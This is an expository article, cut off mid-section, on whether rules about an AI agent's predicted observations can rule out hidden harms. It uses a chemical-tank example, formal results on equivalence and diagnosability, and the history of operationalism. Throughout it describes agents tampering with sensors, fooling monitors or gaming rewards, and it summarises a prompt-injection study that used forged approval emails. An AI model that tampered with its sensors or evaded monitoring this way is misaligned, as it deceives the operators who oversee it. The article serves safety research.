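# Whether Constraints on Predicted Observations Can Exclude Hidden Harms

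## What is a constraint on predicted observations?

A constraint on predicted observations is a rule that tells an artificial agent to discard every plan whose predicted observations look bad. It applies to agents that use a model of their surroundings to predict what each plan would lead to before choosing one. An observation is whatever the agent's sensors deliver at one step, such as a gauge reading or a camera image. Designers can use such a constraint to try to prevent damage, and it is attractive because anyone can check a gauge reading. However, people usually care about what the gauge measures, and about many things that no gauge measures, rather than about the reading itself.

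Suppose an agent looks after a chemical tank. The tank has one gauge, which measures the liquid level, and an alarm that sounds on any day when the reading is too high. A fault makes the tank overflow unless someone deals with it. The agent has four possible policies, where a policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. The operators impose only one constraint, which is that the agent's policy must be predicted to set off the alarm on at most 5% of days. The numbers are illustrative, and all predictions are correct.

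| Policy | Predicted alarm days | Passes the 5% rule? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the tank | 2% | Yes | No harm |
| Freeze the gauge | 0% | Yes | Spill |
| Drain the overflow into unmonitored soil | 2% | Yes | Contamination |
| Do nothing | 60% | No | Spill |

Three of the policies do harm, and the rule stops one of them. Freezing the gauge satisfies the rule through sensor tampering, which means changing what a sensor reports without changing the condition it ought to report. Draining the overflow satisfies the rule because it causes unobserved damage, which is harm in a part of the world that no working sensor covers. The gauge still works, and its low reading is true. Sensor tampering and unobserved damage are both hidden harms, meaning harms that can occur while the observations stay acceptable.

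The rule can even make matters worse. Suppose the agent picks the policy that takes the least effort. Without the rule, it does nothing, the tank spills, and the alarm brings someone running. The rule excludes doing nothing, and the next easiest policy may well be to freeze the gauge, in which case the tank still spills but nobody is alerted.

Some recent planners already work in roughly this way. The planner in *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) simulates each candidate action three steps ahead, discards any whose predicted observations break a safety condition, and declines to act if none remain. Madapathi tested it in small synthetic worlds of 10 or 20 variables, where every variable had its own slightly noisy sensor and no action could disturb the sensors. There was therefore almost no opportunity for hidden harm, and the failures were mostly due to forecasting errors. A planner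 that knew the true dynamics still made unsafe choices at rates between 3.7% and 16%, depending on the world, because it started from noisy readings. A planner that assumed its actions would change nothing made unsafe choices at rates between 27% and 39%.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a looser version of the tank rule. A language model predicts the consequences of a proposed action from the observable context, and a gate sends the action back for revision if the prediction looks risky. On digital office tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four agents tested but used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose for one agent and fell for the other three. The predictions were unreliable, especially over longer horizons, and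 the agents often made poor use of the correct ones.

An inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out. In the tank example, however, better forecasting would not help and could make the constraint less effective. A cruder model that predicted alarms from the liquid level alone, ignoring the possibility of a frozen gauge, would forecast alarms on about 60% of days under the freezing policy, so the constraint would reject the policy. The accurate model accounts for the frozen gauge, so the policy passes.

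### The decision process behind the example

The usual mathematical setting for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process the world is in some state, the agent acts, and the next state follows with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. In the partially observable version, as Kaelbling (1998) sets it out, the agent cannot see the state and receives an observation in its place. The parts are these:

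- The hidden state $s_t$ is the condition of the world at step $t$. For the tank it includes the liquid level, whether the gauge works, and whether the soil is clean.
- The action $a_t$ is what the agent does, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the chances of each next state.
- The observation $o_t$ is what the sensors deliver, here the reading and the alarm, with chances $p(o_t \mid s_t)$.
- The interaction history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_t)$ is everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the chance of each action after each such history.

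A policy and a world together fix how likely every complete history is. In the notation of Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, lightly adapted, the probability of an interaction history that ends at step $H$ is

$$P_\pi(o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_H) = \sum_{s_0, \ldots, s_H} p(s_0)\, p(o_0 \mid s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, p(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}).$$

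The product gives the probability of one possible sequence of events, in which the agent acts, the state changes and the sensors respond at each step. The sum adds these probabilities over all the sequences of hidden states that could produce the same history of actions and observations, so the result no longer depends on the hidden state. Summing over the actions as well leaves $P_\pi(o_{0:H})$, the probability distribution over observation histories (sequences of observations alone) under the policy.

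An observation-only constraint is a set $C$ of permitted probability distributions over observation histories. A policy passes if its distribution $P_\pi(o_{0:H})$ belongs to $C$. For the tank, $C$ contains every distribution under which the expected share of alarm days is at most 0.05. The definition uses distributions because rules such as this one limit expected frequencies, which depend on the probabilities of all possible histories.

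A harm is a set $B$ of state sequences. For the tank, $B$ contains every sequence in which liquid spills or the soil becomes contaminated. The chance that a policy does harm is $P_\pi(s_{0:H} \in B)$. The constraint, however, depends on the probabilities of the observations, which are connected to the states only through the sensors. Freezing the gauge changes the part of the state that determines how the reading depends on the level. No sensor responds to soil contamination, so $p(o_t \mid s_t)$ is the same whether the soil is clean or not.

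Repairing and draining both lead to alarms on 2% of days. If the alarms also follow the same pattern over time, the two policies are observationally equivalent, meaning that every observation history has the same probability under both. Any observation-only constraint must then permit both or forbid both. The frozen gauge is slightly easier to detect, because a working gauge would sound occasionally and an operator could require a few alarms. However, a gauge rigged to sound on 2% of days would also meet that requirement.

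These constraints leave out the agent's actions, which matters because an interaction history does contain the command that froze the gauge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, though it is often far too complicated to use. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designer can simply reward the agent only for as long as its history matches that policy. They concede that this has little practical use, because a designer who knew the right policy could just program it. Similarly, a rule could ban the freeze command in the tank example, but only someone who had thought of freezing the gauge would write it.

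Everitt and colleagues also define tampering more precisely. In their account, the observation depends on the task-relevant features of the state and on a further variable that describes how those features show up in the sensors. Tampering occurs when the agent pushes that variable outside its intended range. Some variation is harmless, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else. The restriction to task-relevant features matters when, for example, an agent holds a photograph in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of the lens, so this counts as tampering only because of the camera's purpose, which can't be found in any list of readings.

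In Kaelbling's formalism, the agent also keeps a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state, which it updates after every action and observation. If the agent has frozen its own gauge and models this correctly, it learns nothing from the steady reading that follows, so its belief that the tank is spilling stays high. That belief is evidence of harm, but the 5% rule does not constrain it.

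### Rewards, predictions and inspections

A constraint on predicted observations is easily confused with a reward signal or with a test on actual observations. A frozen gauge can make all three fail, but in different ways.

A reward signal is a number that an agent receives at every step and tries to make large. Everitt and colleagues show that if this number depends on sensor readings, a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with those readings, that is, a reason to tamper as a means to more reward. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) calls interference with sensors or data collection *measurement tampering*. It distinguishes this from *reward tampering*, in which the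 system alters the reward function itself or the process that calculates the reward.

The tank rule applies to the whole distribution of predicted observations before the agent acts. It permits or excludes policies but doesn't reward them, so a policy with no alarms gets no more credit than one with alarms on 4% of days. The rule by itself therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer a frozen gauge. Any such reason must come from whatever ranks the permitted policies, such as cost. This is only a modest advantage over a reward signal, because nearly every useful agent ranks its options somehow.

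In a test on received observations, an inspector counts the alarms afterwards and compares the count with the limit. The test needs no forecast, so errors in the agent's model cannot distort it, but the inspector sees only one history and has to allow for chance. If alarms sound independently on 2% of days, a properly repaired tank still has about a 6% chance of exceeding the limit over any 20 days. Any spill has already happened by the time the inspector counts, and the frozen gauge has set off no alarms.

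### Why designers start from observations, and the problem this creates

Designers have decent reasons to start with observations. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) notes that developers often cannot directly measure the outcome they want in complex real-world tasks, so they rely on indirect measurements. For example, they check whether a program passes its test cases because they cannot check that it always behaves as intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot meant to keep an office clean. The robot can confirm that the office is clean only through imperfect vision, so the designer might reward it for seeing fewer messes, but the robot could then earn a high reward by closing its eyes.

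There is also a technical reason to constrain observations. Two predictive models may represent the hidden state in entirely different ways, but both have to predict the same sensor readings. Madapathi applied the safety condition to observations because they were the only space that all the models in the comparison shared. Later readings can also correct a forecast of readings, but nothing comparable corrects a forecast about soil that nobody ever samples.

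*Environmental goals*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, is the classic statement of what goes wrong. The designers want the agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed of the room and a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. This works as long as the agent can get the button pressed only by putting a real apricot on the plate. It may fail if the agent can easily make fake apricots that fool the observer, gain control of the button, change how the button affects what the agent receives, or take over the reward channel. In each case the agent gets the percept it learned to pursue, even though the plate may be empty.

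Arbital turns this into a toy problem. During training, the agent can take only a narrow range of actions, and within that range the reward always equals a hidden variable $E_1$, "there is an apricot on the plate". When the range later widens, other hidden variables that had been stuck at zero begin to vary, and some of them yield reward without an apricot and with less effort. Ordinary training would probably produce an agent that makes apricots at first and switches to the easier method later. A solution would be an agent that uses its wider range of actions to produce more real apricots. The entry rules out adding a channel that signals whether anyone has interfered with the reward, unless the agent can eventually interfere with that channel too. A second gauge that monitors the first gauge on the tank is open to the same objection.

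*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that should get food into a room and learns from a camera, a scale and a person with a button. Suppose the system can produce an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the person are. Nothing in the training data favours a real sandwich over this fake. Taylor and colleagues doubt that ever more elaborate sensors will remain reliable against highly capable systems, and would prefer a system that gives a low score to a plan to fool every sensor at once.

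These arguments are about agents capable enough to find the easier route, and have little bearing on a thermostat. They also cover only part of the tank's problem. Every failure on the apricot list is a form of sensor tampering, in which the agent produces the right signal without the right result. But an agent could also put a real apricot on the plate and ruin the kitchen in the process. That damage is a side effect, as is the drained overflow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats side effects under a separate heading and proposes testing for them by having an agent move a block through a room full of vases that nobody has told it to avoid.

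Two proposals try to improve on a rule over predicted observations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) credits Daniel Dewey with the first, an observation-utility agent, which scores predicted interaction histories with its present utility function instead of seeking a reward signal. It therefore judges a plan to seize the reward button by the same utility function that the plan would corrupt. The second, a hidden-state constraint, permits or forbids a policy based on what a model implies about the hidden state. *Physical AI* (2026) gives one possible criterion, which caps the probability that the predicted states violate any safety constraint.

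## When do observations settle whether a harm has occurred?

An observation-only constraint can separate harmful policies from safe ones only if the two kinds of policy lead to different observations. This can be proved no matter how elaborate the constraint is or how well the agent predicts.

For a fixed world, let $\Pi$ be the set of policies available to the agent. A policy is harmful if its probability of causing harm, $P_\pi(s_{0:H} \in B)$, exceeds a limit the operators have chosen, and safe otherwise. A perfect constraint permits every safe policy in $\Pi$ and forbids every harmful one. Such a constraint exists exactly when no safe policy in $\Pi$ is observationally equivalent to a harmful one.

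1. By definition, a constraint $C$ permits a policy $\pi$ when the distribution $P_\pi(o_{0:H})$ belongs to $C$, and forbids it otherwise.
2. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are observationally equivalent, then $P_\pi(o_{0:H})$ and $P_{\pi'}(o_{0:H})$ are the same distribution. That distribution either belongs to $C$ or doesn't, so $C$ permits both policies or forbids both.
3. If $\pi$ is safe and $\pi'$ is harmful, $C$ therefore gets one of them wrong. This holds for every $C$, so no perfect constraint exists.
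4. Now suppose that $\Pi$ contains no such pair. Let $C$ consist of the distributions $P_\pi(o_{0:H})$ of all the safe policies. Every safe policy passes. A harmful policy could pass only by having the same distribution as a safe one, which the supposition excludes, so this $C$ is perfect.

Step 4 shows that a perfect constraint exists but does little to help us find it, because anyone writing down $C$ must already know which policies are safe.

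In the tank example, repairing and draining can be equivalent, in which case any constraint that forbids draining also forbids repairing. This holds whether the constraint limits the average number of alarms, the longest run of alarms or some complicated statistic of the readings.

Operators can always forbid every policy by choosing a $C$ that contains no distributions, but this also rules out every safe policy, including the one that repairs the tank. Forbidding everything prevents harm only if doing nothing is harmless. Here it isn't, because an agent with no permitted plan will do nothing and the tank will spill. A less drastic constraint permits only the safe policies that have no harmful equivalent. How many it permits depends on what the agent can do. An agent that controls all of its sensor readings can reproduce the observations of any safe policy while the tank overflows, so the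 only constraint that excludes every harmful policy is the one that forbids everything.

### Nearly equivalent policies

Exact equivalence is rare in practice. The frozen gauge never sounds, whereas the gauge on a repaired tank sounds on 2% of days, so a constraint on predicted distributions can distinguish these two policies if the predictions are perfect. An inspector who has only the actual observations can distinguish them less reliably.

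A test on received observations accepts some histories and rejects the rest. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of histories:

$$d(\pi, \pi') = \max_A \left| P_\pi(o_{0:H} \in A) - P_{\pi'}(o_{0:H} \in A) \right|.$$

The histories that a deterministic test accepts form one such set $A$, so the test's probabilities of accepting the two policies differ by at most $d(\pi, \pi')$. A randomized test is an average of deterministic tests, so the same bound holds. If the distance is zero, the policies are equivalent and every test accepts them with the same probability.

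Suppose the inspector has only the record of alarms and that days are independent. On a single day, the frozen gauge is certain to be silent and the working gauge is silent with probability 0.98. The distance is 0.02, so one day's record is almost useless for telling them apart. Over $n$ days, the working gauge stays silent throughout with probability $0.98^n$, so the distance is $1 - 0.98^n$, or about 0.87 after a hundred days. The best test at that point is to reject any tank whose alarm has never sounded. This always catches the frozen gauge, but it also rejects about 13% of properly repaired tanks. Getting that figure below 1% takes 228 days, and the tank with the frozen gauge keeps spilling during that time.

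The inspector would do better to use the readings themselves, because a level that never moves looks suspicious within hours. That advantage disappears if the agent rigs the gauge to imitate a working one, because the distance is then zero after any number of days.

Errors in the agent's predictor can make policies harder to distinguish in much the same way. Suppose the predictor forecasts alarms on 1% of days for both the frozen gauge and the repaired tank. Each forecast is wrong by only one percentage point, but because the forecasts are identical, a constraint on them cannot distinguish the two policies. In general, if each forecast is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, two policies up to $2\varepsilon$ apart can have the same forecast. Looking further ahead does not necessarily help, because the error grows along with the difference. Over a hundred days, the predictor gives a probability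 of about 0.37 for no alarms under either policy, when the correct figures are 1 for the frozen gauge and 0.13 for the repaired tank.

A predictor can also make the opposite error and give different forecasts for equivalent policies. The constraint may then permit one policy and forbid the other, but there is no general reason why the forbidden policy should be the harmful one.

### When a hidden fault must show

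Engineers who monitor machines have long faced a stricter version of this question, which is how to tell from a single run whether a fault that no sensor registers directly has occurred. Meera Sampath and co-authors gave the standard answer in 1995 for discrete-event systems, which move from state to state through distinct events. A system is diagnosable if, for some fixed number $D$, an observer who knows how the system works can always be certain that the fault has occurred within $D$ steps after it happens.

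The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) illustrate the definition with four small systems, described here using quiet days and alarm days in place of Bollig's symbols. In all four, a run without a fault is an endless sequence of quiet days.

| Observations from the fault onwards | When is the observer certain? |
|---|---|
| Two quiet days, then alarms for ever | After two steps |
| Quiet days for ever | Never |
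| One blank day, then quiet days for ever | At once |
| Quiet days for some finite time, then alarms for ever | Eventually, but with no fixed limit |

The observer can be certain of a fault exactly when no fault-free run would have produced the same observations so far. Bollig proves that a system fails to be diagnosable within $D$ steps if and only if it has two runs with the same observations, one of which has a fault at some step $k$ while the other is still free of faults at step $k + D$. No monitor can work in that case, by the earlier equivalence argument applied to runs instead of policies. A monitor that raises the alarm on the faulty run also raises it on the fault-free one, because its input is the same.

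This characterisation leads to a mechanical check, which runs two copies of the system side by side. The fault occurs in one copy but never in the other, and the check keeps only the pairs of moves that produce matching observations. If the copies can keep matching for ever, the fault can stay hidden.

Take the system in the first row of the table as an automaton. It has a normal state, a state that it enters when the fault occurs, and an alarm state:

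- From *normal*, a quiet day leads either back to *normal* or, if the fault occurs that day, to *faulty*.
- From *faulty*, a quiet day leads to *alarm*.
- From *alarm*, every day is an alarm day and leads back to *alarm*.

Both copies begin in *normal*. On a quiet day the fault occurs in the left copy, and the pair becomes (*faulty*, *normal*). Another quiet day makes it (*alarm*, *normal*). The next day must be an alarm day on the left and a quiet day on the right, so the copies no longer match, and an observer can be certain of the fault two steps after it happened. The system in the second row differs in that a quiet day leads from *faulty* back to *faulty*, so the pair (*faulty*, *normal*) can repeat forever and the fault may never show. The check stays manageable because the number of pairs is only the square of the number of states. According to *A unified concurrent-composition method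 to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021), the original 1995 method took exponential time, and Jiang and colleagues introduced a polynomial-time method of this paired kind in 2001.

Diagnosability is enough to make a good observation-only constraint possible. If harm is diagnosable within $D$ steps across all the runs that the available policies could produce, then there is a monitor that raises an alarm within $D$ steps of every harm and never raises one on a harmless history. By limiting the predicted probability of an alarm, operators also limit the probability of any harm that happens at least $D$ steps before the end of the forecast. The diagnosability check has to cover all the available policies together, because a harmful run and a harmless run with the same observations may come from different policies, as they do with repairing and draining.

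A delay of $D$ steps matters less for predictions than for inspections. If an alarm sounds two days after a spill, an inspector learns of the spill too late to prevent it, but an agent that predicts the alarm can discard the plan that would cause the spill, as long as its forecast extends two days past the spill. For the system in the last row of the table, however, no forecast of fixed length is long enough for every run.

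Requiring positive evidence of safety, instead of counting the absence of observed harm in a policy's favour, does not solve the problem for a single observer. Bollig shows that an observer can detect every fault within $D$ steps exactly when, as long as no fault has occurred, the same observer can always certify that there had been none up to $D$ steps ago. An observer who can never detect contamination can therefore never confirm that the soil is clean, and a rule that required such proof would forbid the repair.

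A constraint can work even when the harm is not diagnosable. A hundred quiet days can occur whether the gauge is frozen or the tank is repaired, so no monitor can tell with certainty from that record which happened. But freezing the gauge and repairing the tank lead to different probabilities of what is observed, so a constraint on those probabilities can distinguish the two policies if the predictions are accurate.

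### The same question for quantities that vary continuously

Control engineers ask a similar question about systems in which levels and flows change smoothly. Let $x$ be the hidden state, a list of $n$ numbers, with $\dot{x} = Ax$, and let the sensors deliver $y = Cx$. The engineer wants to know some quantity $z = Lx$, such as the amount of contamination, and doesn't need the rest of the state. As Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, set out, the sensor record over a finite time determines $z$ exactly when

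$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix} \mathcal{O} \\ L \end{bmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\, \mathcal{O}, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

The rows of $\mathcal{O}$ describe what the sensors reveal about the state through their values and rates of change. The condition means that $L$ adds nothing new to these rows, so any change in the state that does not affect the sensor record does not affect $z$ either. For the tank, let $x$ hold the liquid level and the soil contamination, and let the gauge measure only the level, so that $C = [1 \;\; 0]$ and $L = [0 \;\; 1]$. If contamination has no effect on the level, both rows of $\mathcal{O}$ have a zero in the second place. Its rank is then 1, and adding $L$ raises the rank to 2, so no amount of gauge data will reveal the contamination. If contamination did affect the level, even slightly, $\mathcal{O}$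 would have rank 2 and the gauge record would in principle be enough to determine the contamination. Rudolf Kalman's classical test for observability is the special case in which $z$ is the entire state.

This test assumes that the engineer knows every input to the system, which is a poor assumption when an agent may be interfering with it. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, adds an unknown input that can act on the state and the sensors at once. In one example, all three components of the state are nonzero, yet both sensors read exactly zero throughout. One sensor measures the first component, but the unknown input enters that sensor with the opposite sign and cancels it. The other sensor measures the difference between two components. These start equal and stay equal, because the system's own dynamics keep them equal and the unknown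 input pushes every component by the same amount. Darouach gives an exact rank condition for the stronger property that zero readings guarantee $z = 0$ whatever the unknown input does. An engineer can use it to compute whether such tampering could hide a nonzero $z$ from a given set of sensors, but must first specify every place where the tampering could enter.

### When harm has an observational definition

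The results so far establish whether observations fix the facts about harm. A designer also needs to write down a rule for inferring those facts from the observations, and it isn't obvious that such a rule must exist. Perhaps the observations determine whether the soil is contaminated, but no formula about gauges and alarms can express how. Evert Beth proved the original form of a theorem about this question in the 1950s.

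Take a theory $\Sigma$, meaning a set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some". It might describe how the plant works. Some of its vocabulary, $\tau$, is observational: "the alarm sounds on day $x$", for example. It also contains a harm predicate $R$, such as "the soil is contaminated on day $x$", and perhaps other terms for pipes and pumps. There are two ways in which $\tau$ could settle $R$:

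- $\Sigma$ *implicitly defines* $R$ in terms of $\tau$ if any two situations that satisfy $\Sigma$, contain the same objects and agree on everything in $\tau$ also agree on $R$.
- $\Sigma$ *explicitly defines* $R$ in terms of $\tau$ if some formula $\varphi$ that uses only the vocabulary $\tau$ satisfies $\Sigma \models \forall x\,(R(x) \leftrightarrow \varphi(x))$. In words, it follows from the theory that $R$ holds exactly where $\varphi$ does.

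The two conditions are equivalent by the projective form of Beth's theorem, as presented in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025). "Projective" means that $\tau$ may leave out other terms besides $R$, as it must here because the pipes and pumps are hidden too.

An explicit definition fixes $R$. The proof of the converse starts with a second copy of the theory, $\Sigma'$, in which every term is marked. If $\tau$ implicitly defines $R$, then $\Sigma$, $\Sigma'$ and the assumption that the copies agree on $\tau$ together imply that whatever is $R$ is also $R'$. This can be rearranged as an implication from a statement in the unmarked vocabulary to a statement whose only unmarked terms belong to $\tau$. By William Craig's interpolation theorem, some formula follows from the first statement, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share, which lies within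 $\tau$. Removing the marks shows that this formula is true of exactly the things that are $R$, so it explicitly defines $R$.

For constraints, it is often more useful to prove that no observational definition of harm exists. It is enough to describe two situations that fit the theory, agree on all observations and differ in harm, a technique known as Padoa's method. Ten Cate and Comer illustrate it with height. "Tallest" is definable from "taller than", but "taller than" is not definable from "tallest", because if Ann is the tallest of three people, either of the others might come second. For the tank, suppose two situations have identical observations over three days, with an alarm on the second, but the soil stays clean in one and is contaminated on the third day in the other. If the engineers' theory allows both, no formula about readings and alarms, however long, can define "contaminated".

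The positive direction can fail if only finite situations count, as an example in ten Cate and Comer's chapter shows. This is not a problem when the horizon is fixed and the number of possible readings is finite, because one could list the harmful histories one by one, although the list for a camera feed would be impractically long. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, makes a similar point about definitions too unwieldy for any human to work with. He also thinks that observable facts seldom determine the theoretical terms of a science, except for terms that scientists stipulate for mathematical convenience.

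Whether a harm can be defined in terms of observations also depends on the theory, and designers are most likely to go wrong here. If the engineers' theory includes the sentence "the gauge always shows the true level", it follows that a spill can be defined simply as a reading above the rim. But if someone freezes the gauge, the theory becomes false and the definition stops being correct. The reward in Arbital's apricot problem stops tracking the apricot in a similar way.

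### Rewards on single observations

In *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, Alexander Turner (2019) applies this dependence on the surroundings to reward functions. Suppose a wise and moral person took as long as necessary to rate how good each image from an agent's camera was, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Turner argues that even this would fail, because many states of the world produce the same image. A black image might mean anything. An image of people dying might show real deaths or a harmless fake, so no rating based on the image alone is right in both cases.

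Instead of trying to rate images correctly, the designer could choose whatever rewards steer the agent well, but then the agent's behavior depends as much on its environment as on the rewards. A reward for blue pixels might lead an agent to look at blue objects. If the agent can also show itself a solid blue picture forever, it will get more reward by doing that. Whether it can depends on the environment, so the designer can't tell from the reward function alone. Turner concludes that, for a farsighted agent that can't see the whole world at once, there may be no reward on single observations for which most of the best policies are desirable.

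Turner states several exceptions to the argument. In a fully observable environment, where each observation identifies the state, there is a reward function whose only optimal policy is desirable, at least if the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that grade whole trajectories of observations or adjust the policy on some other basis. Rewarding recent observations jointly makes little difference unless it covers a very large number of them. Richer observations probably ease the problem.

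Full observability also removes the problem for observation-only constraints, since equivalent policies then lead to the same states with the same probabilities, but only by assuming that neither kind of hidden harm exists. The exception for whole trajectories is less helpful for these constraints. Grading entire histories lets a designer distinguish policies that look alike at each moment but differ over time, such as one under which a gauge sounds at irregular intervals and one under which it sounds every fiftieth day. But the constraints in the equivalence proof already cover entire histories, and they still cannot distinguish repairing from draining.

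### Constraints that also mention actions

Repairing and draining do differ in what the agent does, so a constraint on interaction histories can permit the repair and forbid the drain.

In a single known world, such a constraint can be perfect. For any history $h_t$ that a policy might reach, dividing the probability that the policy reaches $h_t$ and then takes action $a_t$ by the probability that it reaches $h_t$ gives $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$. Two policies with the same distribution over interaction histories therefore choose each action with the same probability after every history they might reach, so they do the same amount of harm. This means no safe policy can share its distribution with a harmful one, and by step 4 of the proof a perfect constraint exists.

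The difficulty returns when the designer isn't sure which world the agent is in. Suppose that draining means opening a valve. At one plant the pipe behind the valve leads to a sealed basin, and at another it leads to bare soil. The gauges, the alarms and the commands are identical. Writing $W$ and $W'$ for the two plants, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$P^{W}_\pi(o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_H) = P^{W'}_\pi(o_0, a_0, \ldots, o_H),$$

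but opening the valve does harm only in $W'$. A rule about observations and actions has to treat the policy of opening the valve in the same way at both plants. If it permits the policy, it allows contamination at the second plant, and if it forbids the policy, it gives up a safe option at the first. Collecting more data of the same kind won't reveal which plant it is. Somebody has to find out where the pipe goes, and that is a fact about the hidden state.

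Rules about actions can still be useful. A designer who knows that a few procedures are harmless can permit only those, without understanding what all the other actions would do. This again excludes some safe policies, and the designer still needs to know something about the hidden effects of the permitted procedures. A list of forbidden actions is less reliable, because an agent forbidden to send the freeze command might get the same result by cutting the gauge's power.

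A recent theorem about prompt injection uses the same kind of pair. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) consider two states of the world that give the agent exactly the same information, including the results of any checks it can run. In the first, a certain action is appropriate, say because the user's manager has approved a payment. In the second, an attacker has invented the approval. Because the agent has the same information in both states, it takes the action with the same probability $p$ in both. It therefore blocks the legitimate request in the first state with probability $1 - p$ and carries out the attack in the second with probability $p$. These probabilities add up to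 1, so at least one of them is one half or more.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that the theorem is conditional. It doesn't establish that such a pair exists in any particular deployment, and a trusted check that distinguishes the two states removes the problem for that pair. Their experiments make the condition look realistic for email assistants. They had one language model write emails to an assistant that the user had not authorised to send anything, and revise them after each failure. The most common successful trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the thread. The assistant eventually sent an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. An assistant could resist these forgeries by ignoring every quoted approval, but it would then ignore genuine approvals too.

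In another of their results, two classifiers built to detect injections did little better than chance, or worse, at telling emails that claimed a false authorisation from neutral ones. The emails in each pair differed by a clause, so the text contained the information needed to tell them apart. The theorem doesn't apply to that failure, and a better classifier might correct it.

Actions can also affect whether a harm is detectable. In *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) observe that engineers often design a system's controller separately from the part that diagnoses faults, and that this can significantly affect which faults are diagnosable. They propose designing the two together. In the tank example, if the controller may never touch the gauge or open the valve to the soil, an overflow has nowhere to drain unnoticed, and the original 5%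 rule becomes much more informative. But to choose those restrictions, the engineer needs a model that already includes the frozen gauge and the contaminated soil as possible hidden states.

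## What was operationalism, and do the arguments against it carry over?

An observation-only constraint tests for safety using only predicted sensor readings. Scientists and philosophers have argued for about a century over a similar idea, operationalism, which holds that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Most philosophers had rejected operationalism by the mid-twentieth century. Several of their objections involve problems that the tank also has, such as instruments that give false readings or are used outside the range where they work. But a constraint on an agent is not a theory of meaning, so some of the objections apply to it better than others.

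### Bridgman's doctrine

The physicist Percy Bridgman gave operationalism its best-known form in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927): "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. To measure a house lot, someone lays a rod along one edge, marks where it ends, moves it forward to start at the mark, and repeats this until they reach the far corner. The length is the number of times the rod was laid down. A careful physicist would also correct for the rod's temperature and many other things.

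Nobody can measure the distance to the moon with a rod, and surveyors use a different method even for large pieces of land. They measure one base line with a tape, sight distant points from both ends, and calculate the other distances from the angles. This method assumes that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclidean geometry, which the rod method did not require. Astronomers have to add further assumptions as the distances grow, such as a link between a star's brightness and its spectral type. At very small scales, physicists obtained the diameter of the electron by solving equations that nobody had verified for lengths that short. Bridgman concluded that the rod and the light beam define two different concepts, which he called "tactual" and "optical" length. People can use one word for both because the results agree wherever both methods work, but he regarded this usage as a convenience,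 since more accurate measurements might one day show that the results differ.

Bridgman's interest in the subject came partly from his own laboratory work, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ways to measure them. The other influence was Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity. Physicists had assumed they knew what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time, and Einstein showed that simultaneity has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to judge it. Bridgman thought that physicists who paid attention to their operations would never have needed such a revolution.

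Psychologists took up the doctrine in the 1930s, especially behaviourists who wanted to replace introspection with something others could observe. Edward Tolman measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding. Koch (1993) complains that psychologists based their reading of Bridgman on little more than one slogan taken out of context. Even the behaviourist B. F. Skinner wrote that nobody could take literally the claim that a concept is "synonymous" with its operations (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*). Bridgman said in 1953 that he had created a Frankenstein. The usual objections therefore damage the slogan more than they damage Bridgman's considered views, but the slogan is the version that most resembles an observation-only constraint.

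### If the gauge defines the level, the gauge cannot be wrong

In *Operationalism*, Gillies (1972) objected that the extreme form of the doctrine makes measuring methods automatically valid, because it gives a concept no meaning beyond the method that defines it. If "overflow" simply means a reading above the rim, then a gauge frozen at half full is correct by definition, even while liquid runs across the floor. No one could accuse the agent of sensor tampering either, because there would be no overflow apart from the reading.

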